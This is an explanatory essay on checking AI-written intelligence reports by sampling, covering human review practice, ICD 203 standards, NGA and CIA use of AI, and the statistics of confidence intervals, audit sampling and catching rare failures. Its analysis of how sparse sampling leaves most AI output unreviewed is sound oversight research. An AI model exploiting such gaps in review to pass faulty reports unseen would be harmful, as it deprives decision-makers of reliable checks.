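# Reviewing AI-written intelligence by sample: what it can and cannot catch

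## How is intelligence analysis reviewed, and what changes when AI writes it?

Finished intelligence is analysis that an intelligence agency writes for decision-makers such as presidents, ministers and military commanders. It differs from raw reporting, which passes on what a source said or a sensor recorded. A raw report might contain an informant's claim that a foreign government is trying to buy missile parts. In a finished assessment, an analyst compares that claim with satellite images, intercepted messages and earlier analysis, and judges how likely the purchase is and why it matters. The reader usually has neither the time nor the access to check the evidence, so the agency has to check it.

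An intelligence agency reviews its analysis at two points. In pre-publication review, someone reads a report before release and can change or stop it. In post-publication evaluation, graders score a selection of published reports to learn how good the agency's analysis is. Agencies expect pre-publication review to cover every report, but AI systems can write faster than people can read, so an agency that relies on them may have to choose which reports people read before release. It would then depend on a sample and on what it can infer from that sample about the unread reports.

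### Review before release

In *Making the Analytic Review Process Work*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Petersen (2005) argued that each piece of finished intelligence should go through three levels of review before publication. Petersen, who had more than thirty years' experience, saw finished intelligence as "a corporate product, not a personal one," in which everyone in the organization has a stake.

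The first reviewer is almost always the drafter's supervisor, who knows the subject well and, after the author, bears most of the responsibility for getting the substance right. The second is a middle manager, who knows less about the subject but more about neighbouring subjects and what policymakers are asking. This manager examines the basis for the argument. The last is an office director or another senior officer, an intelligent generalist who reads as the audience will and can ask the "dumb questions" that would not occur to an expert.

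"Editing is NOT review," Petersen writes. Fixing grammar and flow is a mechanical job for the supervisor or a staff of editors, while review means questioning the evidence and the judgments. Fluent AI-written text may therefore need little editing, but it needs as much review as any other analysis.

Some of the reviewer's questions have right or wrong answers. Petersen remembers a draft that mentioned the China-Thai border area (the two countries share no border). A draft also misstates its source if it says a country acquired a technology when the source said the country was trying to acquire it, even if the analyst believes the deal went through. It is also an error to write "almost every" when the figure is 60 percent. Petersen expects the author and the supervisor to catch these errors, because reviewers higher up probably won't.

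Other questions are harder, such as whether the analyst considered all the relevant evidence, whether that evidence could mean something else, whether the piece says so when it departs from earlier analysis, and whether the reader can tell what is known from what is not. Petersen thinks the hardest question concerns assumptions, which tend to stay implicit. In the 1970s CIA analysts assumed that the Shah of Iran was strong and his opponents weak and divided. In the early 2000s they assumed that Saddam Hussein would not let his chemical and biological stockpiles erode. Petersen argues that both assumptions led analysts to treat what behaviour "could be" as what it "is". A reviewer could have checked the drafts line by line without finding a false sentence.

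All this advice comes from one experienced officer, who concedes that review had many critics. They thought it did little for the product and reduced judgments to the lowest common denominator. Both critics and defenders wanted fewer layers. Still, his scheme gives an idea of how much work review takes. Three experienced people read every piece and talk to its writer, since he wanted review to be "a dialogue not a decree".

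### Grading after release

Evaluation after publication has a basis in U.S. law. Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One of the act's provisions, *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (now section 3364 of title 50 of the U.S. Code), requires the Director of National Intelligence to make a person or office responsible for the quality of finished intelligence. That person or office may not take part in producing any of it, and must carry out detailed reviews "on a regular basis". Each review should cover, among other things, whether the products used all available sources, described how reliable those sources were, and expressed uncertainty properly.

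The statute does not specify how many products to review. It requires the reviewer to choose particular topics each year and review products within them. This is a reasonable way to find lessons for analysts who specialize in areas such as one region or one class of weapon. But because the products are not a random sample of everything the agencies publish, good marks on this year's topics are weak evidence about the quality of other products.

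In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) abolished the yearly briefing at which the intelligence committees, agency heads and training departments heard the review findings. The duty to review remained in the U.S. Code as of May 2026. The same act added an annual survey of intelligence officers about analytic objectivity. It also requires each agency head to track and evaluate the performance of the agency's AI, including its efficacy and trustworthiness, but does not specify a method.

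The grading criteria come from ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. ICD 203 contains nine tradecraft standards, which the table lists by their customary short names. The table's last column is inferred from the wording of the standards and is not part of the directive.

| Standard | What a report should do | What a grader needs to check it |
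|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources | The text and the sources |
| Uncertainty | Give likelihood and confidence, with reasons | The text for the wording; many later outcomes for the odds |
| Distinguishing | Keep information apart from assumptions and judgments | The text and the sources |
| Alternatives | Assess plausible rival hypotheses | The text and knowledge of the subject |
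| Relevance | Address the customer's concerns and the implications | Knowledge of the customer |
| Logic | Put a clear main message first and support it | Mostly the text |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments | The text and earlier reports |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the information allows | The information held at the time, and later events |
| Visual | Use graphics where they help | The text |

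*Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop, 2024), a short study from the National Intelligence University, reports that ODNI applies these standards to a sample of each agency's reports and scores each standard on a four-point scale. ODNI's evaluators review hundreds of products, and Bishop writes that scores have risen steadily over the years. Some critics complain that such grading measures the output of an obsolete production process, he reports, but even critics commonly hold that the standards improve the weakest analysis, if not the best. Rising scores are some evidence that analysts describe sources and uncertainty better than they did, but much weaker evidence that their judgments came true. How closely two graders would agree on a score is a separate problem.

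Each agency must also evaluate its own products. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Controls over the Application of Analytic Standards* (2023) covered the Army, Marine Corps and Navy intelligence centres and US Cyber Command. According to a note under its table of product reviews, there is no required minimum number or percentage, so an organisation could comply whether it graded ten products in a year or a thousand. The public version redacts the figures in the table.

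The three service centres kept their evaluation boards going through the pandemic at a reduced level. Cyber Command held no boards from March 2020 to March 2023, which its officials blamed on reduced staffing under COVID-19 rules. The command broke no rule, because it is not formally a member of the intelligence community and the Defense Department had never required combatant commands to hold such boards. The inspector general also recommended training in ICD 203 for the senior staff who review junior analysts' work, which suggests that some reviewers had not been getting it.

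Evaluation can come very late. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 reports after a presidential advisory board reviewed hundreds from the past decade. The CIA's director said the 19 fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality. One of the three that the agency released dated from January 2015, so readers could have relied on it for eleven years. These figures don't give an error rate, because the announcement omits the exact number of reports the board reviewed and how it chose them.

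### What AI has changed so far

At least one agency already sends out products that no person has worked on. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyses imagery and maps, known as geospatial intelligence or GEOINT. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency now put a standard border around AI-generated products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. An automatically generated matrix on the label shows whether a machine interpreted the image, distributed the product, or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know what they were looking at so they could ask further questions.

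If the label means what Whitworth said it means, NGA publishes these products without reviewing even a sample of them first. He added that a person may still need to double-check work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. NGA would not release an image of the template or its full text, and Whitworth gave no count, so outsiders cannot tell how many such products there are. They also cannot tell how many contain written argument of the kind Petersen's reviewers would have questioned, which matters because a five-page forecast needs a different check from an annotated satellite picture.

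The CIA has taken a smaller step, and accounts of it differ slightly. On April 9, 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* dates the report to the previous year, when the agency had more than 300 AI projects, while Government Executive (2026) says only "recently". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no human was involved, which the other two do not mention. None of them makes clear whether this was a finished assessment or a raw report. In either case, a supervisor could easily read a single report in full.

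The larger changes at the CIA are still plans. Semafor reports that Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years. They would draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions), edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards, with people still in the process. He promised that the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them, which is a little hard to reconcile with having them draft key judgments. Defense One reports that he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. In June 2026, the CIA's director, Ratcliffe, described "widespread adoption of AI" as already under way (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). He gave no figures for AI output, and he insisted that only people can decide which path to follow.

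Figures on volume are scarce, and NGA's need careful reading. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) claimed a nearly eightfold increase in NGA's "key publication rates" over three years, but gave no starting number and did not credit AI with the rise. He also said that NGA's models produce millions of detections (objects picked out in images) a day. In his best-documented case, NGA used automated tools to make 7,500 new maps of Latin America in under eight weeks, a job he estimated would once have taken seven and a half years. One map now takes 20 minutes.

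The map project is a fair illustration of what happens when drafting becomes much faster, although maps and detections are not assessments. An hour spent checking each map would be three times as long as the software took to make it, so checking would go from a small part of the job to most of it. NGA has responded partly by checking the tools, and by May 2025 it had accredited two AI models against its own standards. But accreditation is a judgment about a system in general, and a particular product from an accredited system can still be wrong.

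Congress has also begun to respond. A Senate bill, the Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would write the ICD 203 standards into law and make agencies develop metrics for adherence to them. Most reports of 300 words or more that combine several types of intelligence would need a section explaining their tradecraft, though an AI system could presumably write that section as easily as the rest. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published that August, also describes a provision for a review of how agencies label AI-generated intelligence. Neither document proposes a minimum share of AI-written reports that people must read.

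### Errors on the page and errors in the world

Whoever reads a report, human-written or not, can find only certain kinds of fault in it. Some are on the page. ICD 203 forbids an analyst to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and anyone with the directive to hand can spot a breach. A missing caveat is also there to see, provided the reviewer knows what the source's weaknesses were. A false citation takes more work: the reviewer has to open the source and find that it does not support the claim, or that it does not exist. These are errors on the day of publication, and a competent reader with the right access could establish them that same day. (Whether reviewers actually do is another matter.)

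A single outcome cannot show whether a forecast was sound. Under ICD 203, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, so 20 to 45 of every 100 such forecasts should fail. If a report calls a coup likely and no coup comes, the report may still have been sound. A careless forecast can also come true by luck. A grader can test the odds only by collecting many forecasts and waiting to see how they turn out. The accuracy standard allows for careful assessments that turn out wrong, because it requires the best judgment that the available information permits.

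Reviewers can sometimes uncover hidden assumptions by questioning a human author, even when the text doesn't reveal them. No reader of the Iraq assessments could have learned from the text that the stockpiles were gone, but a reviewer who asked the analysts "what if they are?" might have learned how much of the analysis depended on the stockpiles existing. ICD 203 relies to some extent on this kind of conversation, because it requires analysts to work with awareness "of their own assumptions and reasoning". It is unclear what would satisfy that requirement when the author is an AI system, and a reviewer with a thousand reports to check may have little besides the text to work from.

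### An invented agency

From here on, the arithmetic uses a single invented example. An agency's AI systems write 100,000 assessments a month, and its reviewers can read 1,000 of them.

The 100,000 monthly reports are the population, the whole group the agency wants to learn about. The 1,000 that reviewers read are the sample. The sampling fraction, the share of reports that reviewers read, is 1%, and the other 99,000 go unread.

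Hiring more reviewers would not easily close that gap. Suppose a careful reading takes an hour and a reviewer works 150 hours a month. Seven people can then handle the 1,000 reports. Reading all 100,000 once would take about 670 people, and putting each report through Petersen's three levels would take 2,000 people. If the agency doubled its staff from seven to fourteen, it could sample 2% of the reports.

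The error rate is the share of all reports that contain a given kind of error. One month's reports might have different rates for false citations, missing caveats, and bad forecasts, and the rate for bad forecasts might be impossible to calculate for years. The agency does not know any of these rates in advance, and it reads the sample partly to estimate them.

The agency may also want the sample to serve two other purposes, discovery and interception, which are easy to confuse. Discovery means learning that a kind of failure exists, by finding at least one case. Interception means stopping a particular bad report before anyone acts on it. Suppose 2% of the month's reports, or 2,000, contain a false citation. If the agency picks its 1,000 reports at random, about 20 of them will be faulty. If reviewers recognise even one, the agency has discovered the problem and can start looking for the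 cause. If they read the sample after release, they intercept none of the faulty reports. If they read it before release and recognise all 20, they intercept those 20, but the other 1,980 still go out to readers.

Discovering a fault may be enough if it is common and fairly harmless. It is not enough for a serious failure, a rare error that could lead to a grave decision if someone believed the report. The agency needs to stop the specific report that contains such an error, but each month it releases 99,000 reports that no reviewer has opened.

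## What does a random sample show about the overall error rate?

An agency that reads 1,000 of its 100,000 reports can learn a good deal about the other 99,000 if it picks the 1,000 at random. Suppose reviewers check one month's sample for false citations and find them in 30 of the 1,000 reports. The best single estimate of that month's error rate is 3%, or about 3,000 faulty reports in all. The true number is probably not exactly 3,000, but reviewers can use the sample to calculate a likely range.

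### Why the choice has to be random

If a manager chooses which reports to send for review, the error rate in the sample depends partly on the manager's preferences, to an unknown degree. A random draw removes that influence. *Audit Sampling*, an older guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), describes the usual method, in which a computer generates random numbers and the auditor examines the documents whose numbers match. Every document then has the same chance of being selected, and so does every combination of a given number of documents.

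If 3% of 100,000 reports are faulty, about 95% of the possible samples of 1,000 contain between 20 and 40 faulty reports, and hardly any contain as few as five or as many as 80. A random sample will therefore probably have an error rate close to that of the whole set, whatever the reports are about.

Auditors call such a sample "representative". According to *Characteristics of Audit Sampling*, a chapter in the AICPA's 2017 guide, the word refers to how the auditor selected the sample, not to its size. The chapter adds that a sample generally represents only how often errors occur, not their specific nature. Thirty false citations in a sample are good evidence of how common false citations are, but there may be other kinds of false citation that none of the thirty illustrates.

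### From 30 faulty reports to an interval

Call the true error rate *p* and the number of reports read *n*. The binomial model treats each reading as a separate trial that turns up a faulty report with probability *p*. The probability of finding exactly *k* faulty reports is

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Here $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence of *k* faulty and *n* − *k* sound reports, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of such sequences. If *p* is 3% and *n* is 1,000, the average number of faulty reports is *np*, or 30. The standard deviation, which measures how much this number varies between samples, is $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, or about 5.4. The chance of finding exactly 30 is about 7%.

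The agency has the reverse problem, since it knows it found 30 and wants to know *p*. One solution is an exact confidence interval, which statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the rate at which a sample would contain 30 *or more* faulty reports only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=30}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{1000-k}=0.025$$

The lower end is about 2.03%. The upper end is about 4.26%, the rate at which a sample would contain 30 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time. At any rate outside those limits, a result as extreme as the actual one would be even less likely. The 95% interval is therefore about 2.0% to 4.3%.

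The 95% describes the method. If the agency drew a fresh sample every month and calculated an interval this way, at least 95% of its intervals would contain the true error rate for their month. The agency would not know which intervals missed it.

### Why the 1% share hardly matters

The binomial model is slightly wrong for this case. Reviewers don't read the same report twice, so each reading changes the mix of those that remain. The hypergeometric distribution allows for this. If *D* of the agency's *N* reports are faulty, then

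$$P(X=k)=\frac{\binom{D}{k}\binom{N-D}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The denominator counts all possible samples, and the numerator counts those with exactly *k* faulty reports. The standard deviation is the binomial one multiplied by $\sqrt{(N-n)/(N-1)}$, where *N* is the total number of reports and *n* is the number sampled. That factor is 0.995 for 1,000 reports out of 100,000 and 0.99995 for 1,000 out of ten million. Using the exact distribution instead of the binomial moves each end of the interval by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the agency gets essentially the same interval whether those 1,000 reports are 1% of its output or 0.01%.

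The correction matters only when reviewers read a large share of the reports. If the agency had written 2,000 reports and reviewers had read 1,000 of them, the factor would be 0.71, and the interval would be noticeably narrower. *Audit Sampling* shows how quickly the effect fades as the population grows. For one common test, an auditor needs 45 items from a population of 50, 87 from 500, and 93 from either 5,000 or 100,000.

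The number of faulty reports still grows with output. An error rate of 2.0% to 4.3% means roughly 2,000 to 4,300 faulty reports in 100,000, but 200,000 to 430,000 in ten million. In both cases, the agency would know the rate equally well and its reviewers would have found only 30 of the faulty reports.

### What greater precision costs

The estimated rate typically differs from the true rate by about one standard error, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where *p* is the true error rate and *n* is the number of reports sampled. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the width of the interval takes about four times as much reading. The table shows exact 95% intervals when 3% of the sample is faulty, and the staffing needed if each report takes an hour to review and each reviewer has 150 hours.

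| Reports read | Faulty reports found | 95% interval | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.6% to 8.5% | 1 |
| 400 | 12 | 1.6% to 5.2% | 3 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 2.0% to 4.3% | 7 |
| 4,000 | 120 | 2.5% to 3.6% | 27 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 2.7% to 3.4% | 67 |

(These intervals assume a very large output. If the agency wrote only 100,000 reports, the last one would be about a twentieth narrower.)

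How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision it will inform. A hundred readings may be enough to distinguish a 3% error rate from a 10% one. Distinguishing 3% from 2.5% takes more than 4,000, and an agency would probably do little differently as a result.

### How auditors choose a sample size

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem. They cannot inspect every payment a company makes, so they inspect some and draw conclusions about the rest. In attribute sampling, they estimate how often payments have a yes-or-no property, such as lacking the required approval. They call each such lapse a deviation.

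The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Under its standard *AS 2315*, the auditor first decides on a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still let the auditor rely on the control as planned. For an auditor who wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, the standard suggests 5% or possibly less. The auditor also considers how much sampling risk to accept and the expected rate, which is a forecast based on information such as last year's results.

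Sampling risk is the risk that an auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than they would from checking everything. The AICPA's standard, *AU-C 530 Audit Sampling*, distinguishes two such mistakes. The auditor may think a control works better than it does, which can lead to a wrong audit opinion, or worse than it does, which usually just causes extra work. Auditors worry mainly about overrating the control, so they normally calculate only an upper limit for the deviation rate and assign the whole 5% risk to the true rate being above that limit.

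The best-known sample size is 59, the smallest in which finding no deviations supports a rate below 5% with 95% confidence. If the true deviation rate were 5%, the chance that 59 randomly chosen items would all be clean would be 0.95 to the 59th power, or 4.8%. With 58 items, it would be 5.1%. The PCAOB gives a similar example with 60 items, in which no deviations may be good enough for a tolerable rate of 5% and two or more may not. It doesn't address exactly one deviation, but *Audit Sampling* puts the upper limit in that case at 7.7% at 5% risk, which exceeds the tolerable rate.

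A sample of 59 passes the test only if it contains no errors, which is a problem for an organisation that expects some. An agency with a true error rate of 3% meets the 5% standard but has only a 17% chance of drawing 59 clean reports, so it would fail the test about five times out of six. Auditors therefore plan larger samples when they expect to find deviations. With the tolerable rate still at 5%, *Audit Sampling* gives sample sizes of 93 for an expected rate of 1%, 181 for 2% and 361 for 3%.

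In practice, auditors tend to use small samples. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at six large firms for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* and found that the firms typically plan for no deviations. The experts' planning figures imply samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 with no deviations gives 90% confidence that the deviation rate is below 10%.

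An intelligence agency should be wary of adopting these numbers. The PCAOB cautions that risk levels from other fields may not suit auditing, because an audit combines many related tests. Auditing's risk levels may likewise not suit intelligence work. An auditor who inspects 59 approvals will usually have other evidence about the accounts. A payment without a recorded approval may still be proper, whereas a false citation is itself an error in the product. A 5% error rate at the invented agency would mean 5,000 faulty reports a month.

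With 1,000 readings the agency can set a stricter test. Thirty faulty reports give a one-sided upper limit of about 4.05%, enough to support a claim that the rate is below 5% but not quite enough for below 4%. (What to do after a failed test is a separate decision.)

### What has to be true for the interval to hold

The interval around the estimated error rate accounts only for chance in which reports were drawn. It depends on a complete list of reports, a random draw, an agreed definition of error and reviewers who judge correctly.

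Gaps in the list being sampled are easy to overlook. *Audit Sampling* gives the example of an auditor who wants to test a year's payment vouchers and samples from a filing cabinet. The result applies only to the vouchers in the cabinet. Similarly, an agency that samples from its publishing system would learn nothing about assessments that an AI system sent straight to a commander. Even a complete list of published reports won't include a warning that the AI system should have written but didn't. The PCAOB makes the same point about audits, where sampling recorded items can't reveal omitted ones.

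Choosing every hundredth report may not produce a random sample. *Audit Sampling* gives the example of a construction company that lists its payroll in teams of ten, each with one crew leader. An auditor who takes every tenth name gets either all the crew leaders or none. If the agency's AI systems covered 100 countries in a fixed order, every hundredth report would be about the same country. Five of the six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues allowed "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without any system or conscious bias. Christensen and colleagues cite evidence that auditors may struggle to avoid bias when they select items this way. An agency whose reports are already on a computer has little reason to use haphazard selection, because the computer can pick reports at random.

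Reviewers can also bias a random sample after drawing it. Suppose they lack access to the sources behind 50 of the 1,000 reports and quietly replace those reports with easier ones. The sample no longer covers reports with restricted sources, which might be worse than the rest. Under the PCAOB's guidance for tests of controls, an item that the auditor can't examine by any suitable method should ordinarily count as a deviation. If 30 of the other 950 reports were faulty, applying that rule would raise the agency's estimated error rate from about 3% to 8%.

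The definition of error has to be narrow enough for different reviewers to apply it the same way. *Audit Sampling* accepts "a paid invoice that has not been stamped 'Paid'" as a definition and rejects "lack of effective cancellation of supporting documents". The agency could use "a citation that does not support its sentence", but probably not "weak sourcing". The error rate also depends on whether reviewers count reports or citations. If 3% of reports are faulty, each report has ten citations, and each faulty report has one false citation, then only 0.3% of citations are false. Both figures are correct, and an agency could be tempted to publish the smaller one.

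Reviewers' mistakes are part of what auditors call nonsampling risk, which a larger sample does not reduce. If reviewers overlooked half of all false citations, a measured rate of 3% could mean a true rate of 6%, even if they had read all 100,000 reports.

The confidence interval is valid even if errors are linked, because it accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from drawing the sample at random. Linked errors become a problem when the agency uses one month's error rate to predict the next month's.

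### One average, twenty topics

An overall error rate of 3% may hide a much higher rate on one topic. Suppose the agency produces 5,000 reports on each of 20 topics. If 19 topics have an error rate of 2% and the last has a rate of 22%, the average is 3%. The last topic accounts for 1,100 of the 3,000 faulty reports, and the average doesn't help an official who relies on reports on that topic.

Sorting the findings by topic would reveal a difference that large. About 50 of the 1,000 sampled reports would come from the bad topic, and about 11 of those would be faulty. Errors about a small region are easier to miss. If only 500 of the month's reports concerned the region and 40% of them were faulty, those 200 faulty reports would add just 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. The sample would contain about five reports on the region, and in roughly one month out of seven it would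 include none of the faulty ones.

Smaller differences between topics are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose all 20 topics have a true error rate of 3% and reviewers read 50 reports on each. By chance, about four topics would show no errors, and about four would show three or more, an apparent rate of at least 6%. If a manager ranked the topics on these results, the order would mostly reflect chance. The upper limits in *Audit Sampling* show the same uncertainty: 50 readings with no errors are compatible with a rate of up to 5.9%, and 50 readings with two errors with a rate of up to 12.1%.

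Estimating every topic's error rate as precisely as the overall rate would take about 1,000 readings per topic, or 20,000 a month, before the finite-population correction. The correction matters here because 1,000 is a sizeable share of a topic's 5,000 reports, and it lowers the total to about 16,700. That would occupy 111 reviewers instead of seven. An agency willing to accept the wider interval from 400 readings per topic would need about 53.

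The agency could instead keep its seven reviewers, read 50 reports on each topic every month and pool the results. After 20 months it would have 1,000 readings per topic, but by then it may well have replaced the AI system that wrote the earliest reports.

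## What are the chances of catching a rare, serious failure?

Random samples work well for finding common errors, such as a false citation in 3% of reports. Rare, serious failures are harder to catch because a sample may well contain none. Suppose ten of the invented agency's 100,000 monthly reports contain a serious failure, such as a false claim that a country is moving its missiles. A random sample of 1,000 reports would include an average of 0.1 of these, so in most months reviewers would see none.

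### The odds of reading even one

If a share *p* of all reports are faulty, a randomly chosen report is sound with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* such reports are all sound is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one faulty})=1-(1-p)^n$$

With *p* at 0.01% and *n* at 1,000, this binomial approximation gives 9.5%. A slightly more accurate calculation starts from the ten bad reports. Each has a 1% chance of landing in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%. The agency therefore has a 9.6% chance of reading at least one of them in a given month.

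The chance of catching a serious failure grows over repeated samples. If the AI systems write ten new serious failures every month, twelve monthly samples give reviewers about a 70% chance of catching at least one. This generously assumes that they recognise every failure they read. For a 95% chance in a single month, the agency would have to read about 25,900 reports. At an hour each, that would take 173 reviewers instead of seven.

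| Serious failures per 100,000 reports | Chance of reading one or more in a month | Chance over a year | Readings for a 95% monthly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 11% | 95,000 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 70% | 25,900 |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% | 2,950 |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% | 990 |

Auditors use the same arithmetic in discovery sampling. An auditor worried about fraud picks a rate that would be alarming, then inspects enough items to have a high chance of finding at least one case if the true rate is that high. One case is enough to start an investigation, and the auditor doesn't try to estimate the rate. The agency's 1,000 readings are a good discovery sample for a failure that occurs 300 times a month, but a poor one for a failure that occurs ten times.

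### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose the reviewers read 1,000 reports and find no serious failures. The true rate might be zero, but it might also be low enough for the sample to have missed every case. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set the chance of a clean sample at 5% and solve for *p*:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

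The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, and $-\ln 0.05$ is 2.996. After $n$ clean readings, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, the auditors' sample of 59 clean items supports a failure rate below 5%.

For the agency, 3 divided by 1,000 is 0.3%, or about 300 reports in 100,000. Finding no serious failures in a sample of 1,000 is therefore compatible with about 300 of them a month, though a manager could easily take it to mean that such failures hardly ever happen.

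To lower the upper limit to 0.01%, or ten reports a month, the agency would need to read about 30,000 reports without finding a serious failure. At its present pace this would take 30 months, and the AI systems would have to stay the same throughout. (A sample from a single month would need only 25,900 reports because it would cover a quarter of that month's output.) If just one of the 30,000 contained a serious failure, the upper limit would rise to about 0.016%, and the agency would need to read some 17,000 more to bring the limit back down to 0.01%.

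### How many go out before reviewers see one

Reviewers have a 70% chance of discovering at least one serious failure within a year, but they have far less chance of stopping any particular one. Each has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so even if reviewers do all their reading before release, they can stop at most 1% of serious failures over time. With ten serious failures a month, they would read an average of one every ten months, and the other 99 would be released.

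Reading more reports raises the chance of catching at least one serious failure much faster than the chance of catching any particular one. With 25,900 readings, the agency has a 95% chance of encountering at least one serious failure, but it intercepts only 26% of them on average, so seven or eight of the ten still reach readers every month. When reports are chosen at random, the expected share of failures intercepted can't exceed the share of reports read, and it is lower if reviewers overlook errors. An agency can raise that limit only by reading more reports or by choosing ones that are more likely to be bad.

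Suppose the agency would find and fix the cause of a failure as soon as a reviewer came across one case. Each case has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so on average about 99 would go out before a reviewer read one. That number is the same however rare the failure is, but a rarer failure takes longer to catch: about ten months if there are ten cases a month, and more than eight years if there is one.

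The chance of catching a rare, serious failure depends heavily on the sampling fraction, which hardly affected the estimate of the overall error rate. If output grew to a million reports a month while reviewers still read 1,000, about 999 failures of a given kind would go out before a reviewer read one.

### Why testing cannot establish a very low failure rate

Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when they began to put computers in charge of systems whose failure could kill people. A common target for an airliner is no more than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

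*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods could not measure reliability at the levels such software requires. Reliability growth models use the record of failures during debugging to predict how often the corrected program will fail, but Butler and Finelli found that these models don't remove the need for excessive testing. They also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. The claimed reliability then depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli did not think experiments could justify that assumption at such low failure rates.

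Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what someone should believe after a run of successes. The simplest version of their reasoning starts from complete ignorance, with every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After *n* clean results, the chance that the next *m* are also clean is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost exactly one half. After a thousand clean reports, there would be only an even chance that the next thousand are clean, and about a 1% chance that all 99,000 unread reports are. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify claiming "relatively modest".

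The agency might settle for showing that its AI systems fail seriously in fewer than one in 10,000 reports, rather than one in a billion. Reviewers would have to read 30,000 reports without finding a serious failure, which is expensive but possible. However, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean ten serious failures a month, so it is doubtful that this is good enough.

People always know something about a system before they test it. An engineer may know that a program is short, that a mathematical proof covers its most important part, or that a similar program has run for years without trouble. An agency might know that its publishing software blocks any report that cites a nonexistent document. Such evidence can justify far more confidence than the sample alone, at least for the failures it concerns.

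But sampling does little to confirm these beliefs when the failure is rare. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that a new safeguard has eliminated serious failures or that it has had no effect and ten still occur each month. A monthly sample of 1,000 with no serious failures should raise the manager's confidence in the safeguard from 50% to only 52.5%, because a useless safeguard would produce the same result nine times out of ten. A full year of such samples would raise it to only 77%, while a single serious failure would reduce it to zero. Most of the confidence has to come from the reasons for expecting the safeguard to work, so somebody needs to examine those reasons directly. That is easier for a short program with a written specification than for a large language model, because the model's behaviour comes from training and no engineer can check it line by line.

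### Forecasting rare failures from ordinary outputs

A clean result doesn't show how likely the system was to make an error. Two AI-written reports may both be correct even though the system would almost never have got the first one wrong and had a one in fifty chance of getting the second one wrong. A reviewer can't detect that difference by reading the finished texts, but they can detect it by running the system again on the same material, if they can do so.

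Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a particular behaviour. If a model answers one query 1,000 times and gives a dangerous answer once, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.1%. Even when every answer in a test was safe, the test can therefore still show which queries came closest to producing a bad one.

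The method uses only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The top 1% of queries exceed some probability, and the top 0.1% exceed a higher one. The rise between these two levels gives a rough idea of the level the top 0.001% will exceed. Hydrologists similarly use a few decades of river records to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood.

To make the extrapolation simple, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$, which rises as *p* rises. They assume that for high scores the share of queries above a given score, $S(\psi)$, follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

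$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$$

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S(\psi)$ to 1/*n* then gives the score to expect from the worst of *n* queries:

$$\psi_n\approx-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Because *a* is negative, the expected worst score rises steadily with the logarithm of *n*. Converting the scores back gives forecast probabilities, from which one can calculate the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* queries:

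$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

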